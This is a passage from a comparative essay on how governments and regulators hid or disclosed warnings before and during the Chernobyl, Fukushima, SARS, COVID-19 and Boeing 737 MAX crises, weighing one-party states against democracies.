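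### Repairs to the other reactors

Within six weeks of the explosion, Soviet engineers had drawn up changes for every RBMK. They added 80 to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and began switching to more enriched fuel, which together cut the steam effect of a complete loss of water from about five beta to about one. They raised the normal reserve to between 43 and 48 rods and displayed it in the control room. They replaced the rods with ones that left no water beneath the graphite, and cut the time they took to drop from 18 seconds to 12. They also fitted 24 fast rods that take effect in under 2.5 seconds, required two keys to bypass the emergency protection, and banned steady running below 700 megawatts.

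Most of these measures dealt with faults that the designers had known about for years, and Shteynberg's commission remarked that the list did not fit the official story of operator error. The episode partly supports the case for central command, because once Moscow had decided to act, it could change every reactor of the type without a lawsuit. But it did not close them, and Chernobyl's three surviving reactors went back into service. RBMKs produced almost half of the Soviet Union's nuclear electricity in 1990, which must have made closure unattractive. INSAG had to take much of this on trust, and its account of the repairs repeats the phrase "INSAG has been told".

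### A Soviet accident?

Many writers treat Chernobyl as a product of the Soviet system. Reason blames central planning as well as secrecy. Planners were in a hurry because they had started late on nuclear power, and containment buildings would have raised the cost of each plant by 25 to 30 per cent and upset the five-year plan. *What "Chernobyl" Teaches Us About the Superiority of Democracy* (Nygård and Dahl, 2019), written by two researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo in response to a television drama, argues that people in a dictatorship are never quite safe, so they do not pass bad news upwards, and that this made the accident unavoidable.

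The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Bad news did reach senior people through the Kurchatov Institute and the KGB, but they had no reason to act on it and no outsider could question them. A stricter limit on withdrawn control rods might have prevented the accident and would have cost almost nothing. An IAEA engineer thought a Western-style containment building would have made a huge difference, but Shteynberg's commission found that nobody had done enough research to tell.

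Critics of nuclear power object that calling the accident "Soviet" excuses the industry elsewhere, and they have a point about how the industry used the word. The European Nuclear Society stresses that no other country built the RBMK and that its design could not have been licensed elsewhere, and it says the crew caused the accident by switching off safety systems. Nuclear Engineering International describes how Western nuclear professionals, who had to reassure a worried public, emphasised the differences between the reactors while endorsing the Soviet account of human error. Both claims suited them because neither required any change to their own plants. Still, the RBMK was a worse design. An American regulator would not have taken orders from the ministry that designed the reactor, and it would not have licensed a reactor whose shutdown system could increase its power.

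### Fukushima

Japan is a test of both positions, because it is a democracy with a free press and its reactors were of Western design. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings.

The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for waves of about six metres. In 2002 a government earthquake panel had warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. In 2008 TEPCO used the panel's work to calculate that waves at the plant might reach 15.7 metres. Executives considered the figure too speculative to act on, asked a society of civil engineers to review the method, and did not build a higher wall. TEPCO reported the figure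 to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The warning from the Ignalina tests closely resembles the one before Three Mile Island. In both countries, specialists found a danger that would have been expensive or embarrassing to deal with, and their superiors decided it was too unlikely to matter. Reporters did not know about either warning before the accidents.

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate the Fukushima disaster. In July 2012 it concluded that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The main regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as in the Soviet Union before 1984. This was regulatory capture in a country where voters could have removed the government at any election. It counts strongly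 against the idea that only a one-party state could have neglected a known fault for so long, as happened at Chernobyl. It also undermines the industry's reassurance that accidents on this scale happened only with Soviet reactors.

In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "Made in Japan" and traced it to habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Like calling Chernobyl "Soviet", this label invites foreign operators to think that the lesson does not apply to them.

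Japan and the Soviet Union differed much more after their accidents than before them. The Japanese government declared an emergency within hours and ordered people within three kilometres to leave that evening, before any large release. By the next evening it had extended the evacuation zone to 20 kilometres. Fukushima's reactors failed more slowly than Chernobyl's, so Japanese officials had time that Soviet officials did not, but the tsunami had wrecked roads and telephone lines.

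Japan's disclosure had serious gaps. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word. The government had computer forecasts of where the radioactivity might go but did not publish any until 23 March, and by then some evacuees had moved into the path of the radioactivity. The public heard of TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate within six months of the accident, while Soviet citizens waited about five years for a full official account of the faults in the RBMK.

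Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, largely because local authorities would not agree to restart reactors stopped for routine inspection. A new regulator, separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power, took over that September. Kurokawa's commission held most of its hearings in public and reported 16 months after the Fukushima accident. Shteynberg's commission, which was just as critical of its own country's nuclear officials, reported in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up.

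## SARS in 2003 and the first weeks of COVID-19

Most epidemics start in nature, but they test a state's reporting chains in much the same way as technological failures do. A doctor notices something odd and tells a superior, and the news passes through a hospital, a city and a ministry until it reaches someone who can act. Anyone along the way may have a reason to play it down. China is a useful case because it rebuilt its reporting chain after the SARS epidemic of 2002–03 and needed it again in December 2019, when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan.

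An expert group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) found that the available evidence suggests the COVID-19 virus came from animals, but that a laboratory leak remains possible because China has not shared much of the data needed to judge (WHO, 2025). American intelligence agencies are divided. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 memorandum in which three agencies leaned towards a laboratory accident and four towards a natural origin. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact. Officials in Wuhan faced the same decisions about warning the public whichever explanation is right.

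### A "top secret" report in Guangdong

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349. The earliest known patient fell ill in mid-November 2002 in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang describes the official response in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Health workers had noticed a "strange disease" by mid-December, and on 2 January 2003 a team of experts concluded that a virus was causing it. The health ministry in Beijing sent its own experts on 20 January, and a week later they finished a report with their provincial colleagues.

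The report was marked "top secret", so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The province then sent a bulletin to its hospitals, but most of the staff were away for the Chinese New Year.

The law discouraged everyone involved from speaking out. An outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who disclosed it earlier risked prosecution. Provinces could publish information about outbreaks only with the ministry's permission. Local officials had no legal duty to report the new disease, because "atypical pneumonia" was not on the list of diseases they were required to monitor.

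The public found out anyway when people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began sending text messages about a "deadly flu" on 8 February. Shoppers soon emptied the pharmacies of antibiotics. On 11 February provincial officials held press conferences and reported 305 cases, and the city government announced that it had the illness "comprehensively" under control. After some reports questioned the official handling, the provincial propaganda office stopped the coverage on 23 February. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, was about to hold its annual meeting in Beijing and install a new government.

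Other hospitals suffered most from the secrecy. Guangdong's health officials could not discuss a top secret report with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong. When a military hospital in Beijing admitted northern China's first SARS patient on 2 March, its doctors knew little about the disease. By then a doctor from Guangdong had infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and they carried the virus to Canada, Vietnam and Singapore.

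Secrecy was only part of the reason China struggled to control SARS. The Guangdong report did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious, so sharing it more widely might not have helped people protect themselves much better. By the end of February, nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 patients were health workers. On 18 February, the chief virologist of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) wrongly blamed chlamydia after examining only two samples. Canada, which had no news blackout, also struggled to control SARS.

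### Jiang Yanyong's letter

In Beijing the concealment was more deliberate. Medical staff in the capital's military hospitals were briefed on the danger in early March but told not to publicise it in case it disturbed the congress. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld its SARS figures from the health ministry until mid-April. The city government hid the scale of the outbreak from the party leadership. On 2 April the premier, Wen Jiabao, chaired a meeting that declared SARS under effective control, based on a health ministry briefing.

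Huang attributes this partly to officials' incentive to send only good news upwards. He also stresses how divided the Chinese state was below the top. The health ministry could not give orders to the army or to a provincial government, and its minister had no seat in the Politburo, the party's inner leadership. Central leaders were slow to act because they first had to persuade or overrule their own subordinates.

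In early April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that China was safe and that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old retired surgeon at a military hospital and a member of the Communist Party, knew that a single army hospital had admitted about 60. He sent an e-mail to two television stations accusing the minister of lying. Neither station followed up, but the American magazine *Time* obtained the e-mail and published the story on its website on 9 April.

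Eight days later the party's top committee warned officials against covering up cases. On 20 April the leadership removed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and the government raised the capital's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339. Jiang's letter had added to pressure from abroad. WHO had advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, and the *Wall Street Journal* had called on other countries to suspend travel links with China. A free press helped to end the concealment, as in Sen's argument, but it was a foreign press and depended on an insider willing to risk punishment.

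Chinese newspapers praised Jiang for a time. In 2004 he wrote to the leadership again, asking it to admit that the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 had been wrong. The army detained him for about seven weeks and then kept him under watch, at times under house arrest, until he died in March 2023 at 91. Jiang had exposed a minister in his first letter but challenged the party itself in his second, so the different responses fit the model of Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, in which a ruler gains from criticism of his subordinates but not of himself.

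### How China contained SARS

Once the leadership had committed itself to containing SARS, the state moved very fast. The central government sent inspection teams to 26 provinces to look for unreported cases and ordered every province to report its daily count by noon the next day. By 7 May the authorities had quarantined 18,000 people in Beijing. Villages across the country set up roadside booths to examine everyone who entered or left. The government paid for patients' treatment. By the end of May it had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. WHO lifted its warning against travel to Beijing on 24 June, and the last two patients left hospital on 16 August.

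This is good evidence for the advantages of central command, though the virus made the job easier. People with SARS passed it on mainly after they became seriously ill, so isolating the sick broke most chains of infection. The campaign also revived some of the old incentives. When leaders demanded fewer cases, officials reported fewer. Local officials found it safer to be too harsh than too lenient, and Shanghai was still quarantining healthy visitors from affected regions in early June.

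A laboratory accident in the spring of 2004 tested whether the new candour would last. A postgraduate student and another researcher caught SARS at the national virology institute in Beijing, where staff had handled virus that they wrongly believed to be inactive. The student fell ill on 25 March and infected a nurse and her own mother, who died. Nine people caught the disease in total. The health ministry announced the first suspected cases about four weeks after the student fell ill, closed the institute and quarantined hundreds of people. The head of China CDC resigned. Doctors had missed the first case for weeks, but compared with the Soviet response to the Sverdlovsk leak, the government disclosed the outbreak promptly and made a real attempt to correct what had gone wrong.

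### Reporting past the local officials

The largest reform was to the reporting chain. For decades, counties had posted monthly totals to the city, the city to the province and the province to the ministry. This took 30 to 40 days, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers sped up the process in some places from the 1980s, but the figures still passed through every level of government, and officials at each level could delay or alter them.

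In 2004 China replaced this chain with an online reporting system. A hospital that diagnosed a listed disease was to enter the individual case within 24 hours, and China CDC could see the entry without waiting for the city or province to forward it. Local health offices still had access to the data and checked the entries, but an official who wanted to hide an outbreak would now have to stop doctors from entering cases.

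The network cost 730 million yuan, about $90 million at the time, and local governments paid most of it. By April 2014 it reached 98 per cent of health facilities at or above county level and 94 per cent of those in townships, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. *Early Warning of Infectious Diseases in Hospitals* credits it with making reports ten times faster. China also revised its law on infectious diseases and added the category "pneumonia of unknown cause", so that doctors could report a new illness before it had a name. In 2019 Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, said he was confident that the country would not have another SARS epidemic because its surveillance network was so good.

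The reforms did much less for the public's right to know. On 12 May 2003, the day the government issued new rules requiring officials to report emergencies truthfully, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread "rumours" about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. Police investigated 107 such cases. Huang predicted in 2004 that, without deeper political change, China would probably repeat the pattern of cover-up and inaction.

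### Wuhan, 24 December to 23 January

The main events of the first month, as journalists, official inquiries and the people involved have since described them, were these:

- 24–27 December 2019. Wuhan Central Hospital sends a sample from a pneumonia patient to a commercial laboratory, which finds a new coronavirus similar to the SARS virus. At another hospital, the lung specialist Zhang Jixian sees a couple and their son with matching lung scans, suspects an infectious disease and alerts the district health authorities.
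- 30 December. Ai Fen, who runs the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, receives a test report on a patient that mentions SARS. She circles the word in red and sends a picture to a colleague. It reaches Li Wenliang, a 34-year-old eye doctor at the same hospital, who warns his former classmates in a private chat group. The city's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices about the pneumonia, and both the notices and Li's message leak onto the internet.
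- 31 December. The commission publicly reports 27 cases and says it has found no clear evidence that the disease spreads between people. WHO's office in China picks up the statement from the commission's website, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021).
- 1–3 January 2020. Officials close the seafood market where many of the patients had worked or shopped. Police announce that they have dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Ai's hospital reprimands her, and Li signs a police statement admitting to "untrue" remarks. The national health authorities tell laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission.
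- 2–11 January. Several Chinese laboratories decode the genome, the virus's full genetic sequence, which other countries need in order to make tests. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, has it by 5 January. On 11 January a colleague in Australia, Edward Holmes, posts it online with his consent. The authorities close Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day.
- 6 January to mid-month. The city reports no new cases while its own legislature and then the provincial one hold their annual meetings.
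- 14 January. Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission (the former health ministry), tells provincial officials in a closed teleconference that this is the most severe challenge since SARS and that the virus may be spreading between people. On the same day WHO publicly repeats the Chinese finding of no clear evidence of this.
- 20 January. Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist whose frankness during SARS had made him famous, confirms on state television that people are infecting one another. WHO says the same on 21 January.
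- 23 January. At 2 a.m. the city announces that it will close its airport, stations and roads out at 10 a.m. Wuhan has 11 million inhabitants. The mayor later says that about five million people had left before the lockdown, many of them for the New Year holiday.

Li caught the virus from a patient in early January and died on 7 February. His death caused an outburst of public anger that censors struggled to contain. In March a central government inquiry found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family. That month a Chinese magazine published an interview in which Ai regretted not warning more people. Censors deleted it, so readers reposted it in emoji and Morse code to evade them.

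### Why the website did not help

The first obstacle was technical. According to the study of early warning in hospitals, the network worked best for diseases already on its list and could not raise an alarm by itself when unusual cases accumulated. A doctor could report an unexplained pneumonia only after ruling out common causes and consulting the hospital's specialists, and doctors had rarely used the category.

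Local officials then interfered with reporting, much as they had in 2003. Hospitals consulted city and district health officials, who wanted to control what was reported to Beijing, rather than simply entering suspicious cases on the website. A *New York Times* investigation in March 2020 reported that China CDC learned of the outbreak from the leaked notices. For about two weeks, officials in Wuhan also used a narrow case definition that in practice required a link to the seafood market. This tended to exclude patients with no such link, who would have been the best evidence that people were infecting one another.

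The 2004 reform let doctors report directly, but the same people still decided their careers. Direct reporting helps only if doctors feel safe using it, and Li's punishment, broadcast on national television, would have shown doctors across the country what to expect.

Beijing was at least partly responsible for the second half of the delay, which local obstruction does not explain. By 31 December the national authorities knew about the outbreak and had sent a team to Wuhan. By 14 January they privately suspected that it could spread widely and began to prepare hospitals and provinces across the country, but they did not tell the public for another six days. Xi Jinping, China's leader, later said in a published speech that he had given instructions on the epidemic as early as 7 January. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television on 27 January that a local government could release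 such information only once it had authorisation, the same rule that had kept Guangdong silent in 2003.

*How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* accepts that the network failed to raise a prompt alert, but adds that even the most advanced systems can be late to flag a new disease. That is a fair defence of the last days of December. Doctors recognised the new disease in about a week, which is quick, and the world had its genome less than two weeks later, compared with about five months for SARS. The defence is much weaker for January. Chinese researchers later examined the first 425 confirmed patients and found that the virus had been spreading between close contacts since the middle of December, and that several health workers had fallen ill by 11 January. The study that describes the reporting network calls China's response "organized and transparent", which is hard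 to reconcile with the warning of 14 January.

### What earlier action would have saved

WHO's member states asked for an outside review, and the resulting Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published an interim report in January 2021. It concluded that the early signs could have been acted on "more rapidly" (quoted in Protothema, *Independent Panel says WHO and China failed to act fast*, 2021) and that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020 (The Week, *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*). The panel's final report, in May 2021, also found that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020 instead of 30 January, and that most governments then wasted February waiting to see what would happen.

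Shengjie Lai, Andrew Tatem and colleagues at the University of Southampton estimated in *Nature* in 2020 how the Chinese delay affected the number of cases. They used mobile phone movements to model how the virus spread between Chinese cities, then ran the model again with the same restrictions starting earlier. In the model, starting one week earlier reduced the number of cases in China up to the end of February by 66 per cent, two weeks earlier by 86 per cent and three weeks earlier by 95 per cent.

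The largest of these figures is for a lockdown three weeks earlier, when Wuhan had a few dozen known patients and no confirmed deaths. No government would have sealed off a city of 11 million people on that evidence. The one-week figure is much more realistic. China locked down Wuhan three days after confirming human transmission. If it had made its private warning public on 14 January and acted at the same speed, the lockdown would have begun on 17 January, six days sooner, and perhaps prevented more than half of the cases.

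It is less clear that this would have prevented the pandemic. Thailand had found an infected traveller from Wuhan by 13 January, and unlike SARS, the new virus often spread from people who did not yet feel ill. Other countries would probably have received fewer cases and had about a week longer to prepare, though most made poor use of the weeks they did have.

### The same weeks in the United States

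The American government knew about the outbreak by the first days of January. It set up a task force at the end of the month, and on 31 January it declared a public health emergency and barred entry to most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). It also needed a test to find the infections already in the country.

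The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, quickly designed a test for the virus and began shipping kits to state laboratories in the first week of February. The test looked for three pieces of the virus's genetic material. Within days, many laboratories found that one of the three gave a positive signal even for clean water. The CDC acknowledged the problem publicly on 12 February but took another two weeks to find a workaround, which was to ignore the faulty component. Its scientists later concluded that this component had a design flaw and that another had been contaminated. NPR, the public radio network, reported in November 2020 that a last-minute check at the CDC had suggested the kits might fail a third of the time, and that the agency had shipped them anyway.

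University and commercial laboratories could have filled the gap, and many of them normally develop tests for their own patients without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The government's emergency declaration made this harder, because the FDA then expected them to apply for authorisation first. The FDA relaxed the rule on 29 February. Until late February, the CDC also advised testing only people who had travelled to China or been close to a known patient. Doctors in California waited days for a test on a seriously ill woman who met neither condition, and on 26 February she became the first known American case with no traceable source. By the end of the month the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people, while South Korea had tested tens of thousands.

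In Seattle, the infectious disease specialist Helen Chu had thousands of nasal swabs from an influenza study. Federal and state officials would not let her team test them for the new virus, because the laboratory was not approved for that use and the patients had not consented to it. On 25 February the team tested them without permission and soon found an infected teenager who had not travelled. Officials told them to stop. Chu described this to the *New York Times*, which published her account on 10 March. She had broken the rules to give a warning, as the Wuhan police believed Li had, but she kept her job and no one made her sign a confession.

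On the day that Chu's team began testing, Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters that the virus would almost certainly spread in the United States and that disruption to everyday life "might be severe". She said she had told her own children to prepare for it. Share prices fell sharply. Other officials contradicted her within hours. President Donald Trump was furious and said the next day that the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero". Messonnier stopped appearing at briefings in March, and the CDC then held no regular briefings of its own for more than two months. She left the agency in 2021.

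Trump knew more than he told the public. On 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward, in a recorded interview, that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than a severe flu. Later that month he publicly compared it to flu. On 19 March he told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down," and said he did not want to create a panic. Other warnings also stayed inside the government. On 29 January his trade adviser Peter Navarro wrote a memorandum describing a worst case of more than half a million American deaths. Reuters reported on 11 March that the White House had told health officials to treat their most important meetings on the virus as classified, which kept out experts without security clearance. Guangdong's health officials had run into the same problem with their top secret report.

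The federal government advised Americans to avoid gatherings and work from home on 16 March, nearly three weeks after Messonnier's warning. Using a model, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated that the country would have avoided around half of the roughly 65,000 deaths reported by 3 May if it had adopted its restrictions one week sooner. As with the Chinese study, the estimate assumes people would have obeyed just as readily when the danger was less visible.

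### How soon the public found out

| What officials knew or had got wrong | Known inside | Public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS outbreak in Guangdong | Report of 27 January 2003 | 11 February 2003, after 15 days | Provincial officials, after rumours spread by text message |
| Scale of SARS in Beijing | Early March 2003 | 9 April 2003, after about five weeks | Jiang, through *Time* |
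| Pneumonia cluster in Wuhan | 27 December 2019 | 30–31 December 2019, after about four days | Leaked notices, then the city |
| COVID-19 genome | By 5 January 2020 | 11 January 2020, after about six days | Zhang Yongzhen and Holmes |
| Likely human transmission of COVID-19 | 14 January 2020 | 20 January 2020, after six days | Zhong, on state television |
| The private warning of 14 January | 14 January 2020 | 15 April 2020, after three months | Associated Press, from internal documents |
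| Faulty CDC test | About 8 February 2020 | 12 February 2020, after about four days | The CDC |
| Navarro's memorandum | 29 January 2020 | 7 April 2020, after ten weeks | Axios and the *New York Times* |
| Trump's private view of the virus | 7 February 2020 | 9 September 2020, after seven months | Woodward |

China disclosed the Wuhan outbreak much sooner than it had disclosed SARS, and both disclosures were quick compared with those of Sverdlovsk or Kyshtym. The reforms and the internet probably both helped. But a few days' delay matters more in an epidemic than in most accidents, because infections can multiply quickly. In Wuhan, the number of infections was growing several-fold every two weeks.

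The longest delay in the table is American, partly because the journalist Bob Woodward kept his recordings of Trump for his book. He said he had needed time to check whether what Trump told him was true, but many people criticised him for waiting. The recordings mainly revealed that the president had misled people on purpose, since anyone could already have learned from Messonnier, other scientists and the news from Wuhan that the virus was dangerous. In China, the concealed fact was that the disease spread between people, and Wuhan's residents had no other trustworthy way to learn it. One neighbourhood there held a banquet for tens of thousands of families on 18 January.

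The United States failed mainly at detection. Messonnier could warn that the virus was coming, but without tests nobody could tell where it was already spreading. In April 2020 a medical examiner in California found that a woman who had died at home on 6 February, three weeks before the country's first reported death, had been infected. A free press could not report infections that had not been detected, just as it could not report the plutonium in Denver's air in 1957.

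Two other democracies did far better. Taiwan's officials noticed the online messages from Wuhan and began inspecting passengers on flights from the city on the evening of 31 December. South Korea's health officials met test manufacturers in January and approved a commercial test on 4 February. Both had learned from earlier failures. Taiwan had suffered a serious SARS outbreak in 2003, and in 2015 the South Korean government had refused for more than two weeks to say which hospitals had patients with MERS, a related disease. Public anger there led to a law requiring such disclosure. Their record suggests that a democracy can correct itself thoroughly after a recent fright and embarrassment, though democracy does not guarantee a quick response.

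Both of the larger countries have corrected only some of the failures that COVID-19 exposed. China's leadership dismissed the party chiefs of Hubei province and Wuhan in February 2020. It later created a stronger national disease control agency, and a revised law that took effect in September 2025 protects people who report a suspected outbreak in good faith if it turns out to be a false alarm. That addresses part of what happened to Li. But in December 2020 a court sentenced Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who had filmed in Wuhan's hospitals and streets during the lockdown, to four years in prison. When WHO announced its expert group's findings in June 2025, China still had not given it the hundreds of early genetic sequences it had requested.

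In 2022 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, admitted that the agency had made serious mistakes over testing, data and communication, and announced a reorganisation. Congressional committees held hearings and published reports that split largely along party lines. The accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody according to official estimates, led to a presidential commission within two weeks. Congress considered creating a similar body for COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, but never did. A group of experts led by the historian Philip Zelikow, who had directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, had been preparing to support such an inquiry. When Congress did not create one, the group published its own account in 2023, though it had no power to compel anyone to testify.

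## The Boeing 737 MAX and China Eastern flight 5735

On 11 March 2019 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the Boeing 737 MAX, which had crashed twice in less than five months. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft as safe, grounded it two days later. But when an older model of 737 flown by China Eastern crashed in 2022, the CAAC withheld the evidence from the public, and an American agency released the flight recorder data.

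### A system that relied on one sensor

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, so Boeing had to mount them further forward. When the nose was at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the engines produced extra lift ahead of the wing, which tended to raise the nose further. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

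In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and only if two kinds of instrument both indicated a sharp manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it act on a reading from just one of the two fuselage sensors that measure the angle of the airflow. Because MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

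Some Boeing employees had seen parts of the danger. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could trigger the system.

Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS because it wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 crews to the MAX with a short computer course. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring more certification work and training. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without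 knowing how powerful the system had become.

### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The next morning's crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

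On 7 November the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive on how to handle a stabiliser that moved by itself, but the directive did not name MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines three days later, and many American pilots learned only then that their aircraft had the system.

In early December 2018, FAA specialists estimated that, if nothing changed, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to grow to several thousand aircraft flying for decades. They assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail to cope with the fault. Because fewer than 400 aircraft were in service, the estimated danger was small for the months Boeing needed to rewrite the software, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told congressional staff that he had not known of the analysis. The public first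 heard of it at a House hearing in December 2019.

The assumption about pilots was badly wrong. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Nairobi. The crew flipped the switches that had saved the flight from Bali, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. It crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, only the one with an extra pilot in the cockpit survived.

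Boeing's defenders blamed the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected the photographs its mechanic offered as proof of the repair because they showed another aircraft. But the House committee noted that both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Although bad maintenance explains the faulty sensor, it does not explain why one faulty sensor could bring down an airliner.

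### Three days in March 2019

On the morning after the Ethiopian crash, the CAAC gave Chinese airlines until 6 p.m. to ground their 96 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of the world fleet. It acted without recorder data, citing the crashes of two new aircraft of the same type shortly after take-off and its "zero tolerance" for safety hazards. Li Jian, a deputy head of the CAAC, said it had pressed Boeing and the FAA about the software after the Lion Air crash without getting a clear answer.

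Indonesia grounded the aircraft the same day, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. On 13 March, satellite tracking and wreckage from the site linked the second crash to the first, and the United States grounded the aircraft a few hours after Canada did.

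The FAA said in its defense that it acted on data, which is a reasonable rule for most crashes, since two aircraft of one type can crash for unrelated reasons. But the FAA already knew of a fault that could cause such a crash, and its own specialists had forecast more of them. The CAAC knew much less but made the better decision. Central command in a one-party state doesn't explain the difference, because the FAA could also ground the whole American fleet with one order, and eventually did.

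### Caution or trade rivalry

In March 2019 China and the United States were in a trade war. Boeing was America's largest exporter, and the Chinese state company COMAC was testing the C919, an airliner meant to compete with the 737. Grounding the MAX embarrassed Washington and did China little diplomatic harm.

Caution still explains the order better. Countries with no quarrel with Boeing also grounded the plane within two days, and the grounding hurt China's own state airlines, which later sought compensation. The CAAC also wasn't risking its own reputation, because others had designed and certified the aircraft, whereas the FAA would have had to admit its own mistake. In this respect, the CAAC was more like the Swedes who detected Chernobyl's fallout than like the Soviet ministries.

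Rivalry between the United States and China may explain more of what followed. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors and act only once per event, and simulator training had become compulsory. The CAAC approved the changes in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on a MAX until January 2023. Few people in China were flying because of the pandemic, so airlines had little need of the MAX, but political relations were also poor. In April 2025, during another tariff dispute, Chinese airlines stopped accepting new Boeing jets for about a month, and some of the jets were flown back to Seattle.

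### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

For decades the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because it can't hire enough specialists of its own. At Boeing about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees, but when they approved a design they were supposed to judge it as the FAA would. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and flying became extremely safe while this arrangement was in use. But an employee who raises a problem may delay his own employer's product. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. At least four employees in the unit knew of the test pilot's ten-second result, and none reported it to the FAA.

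The House committee began its investigation within days of the second crash. Over 18 months it held five hearings, collected about 600,000 pages of records and heard from many whistleblowers. Its Democratic staff wrote the final report, which blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness. The report attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture", the problem that Kurokawa's commission had found in Japan. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault.

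In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Their employees can still do certification work for the FAA, but the FAA must approve each of them, and supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. An expert review ordered by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing employees still feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. A month earlier a panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA limited Boeing's production and, until September 2025, let no Boeing employee sign off a finished MAX.

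### The prosecution of Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. It agreed the same day to defer prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person charged.

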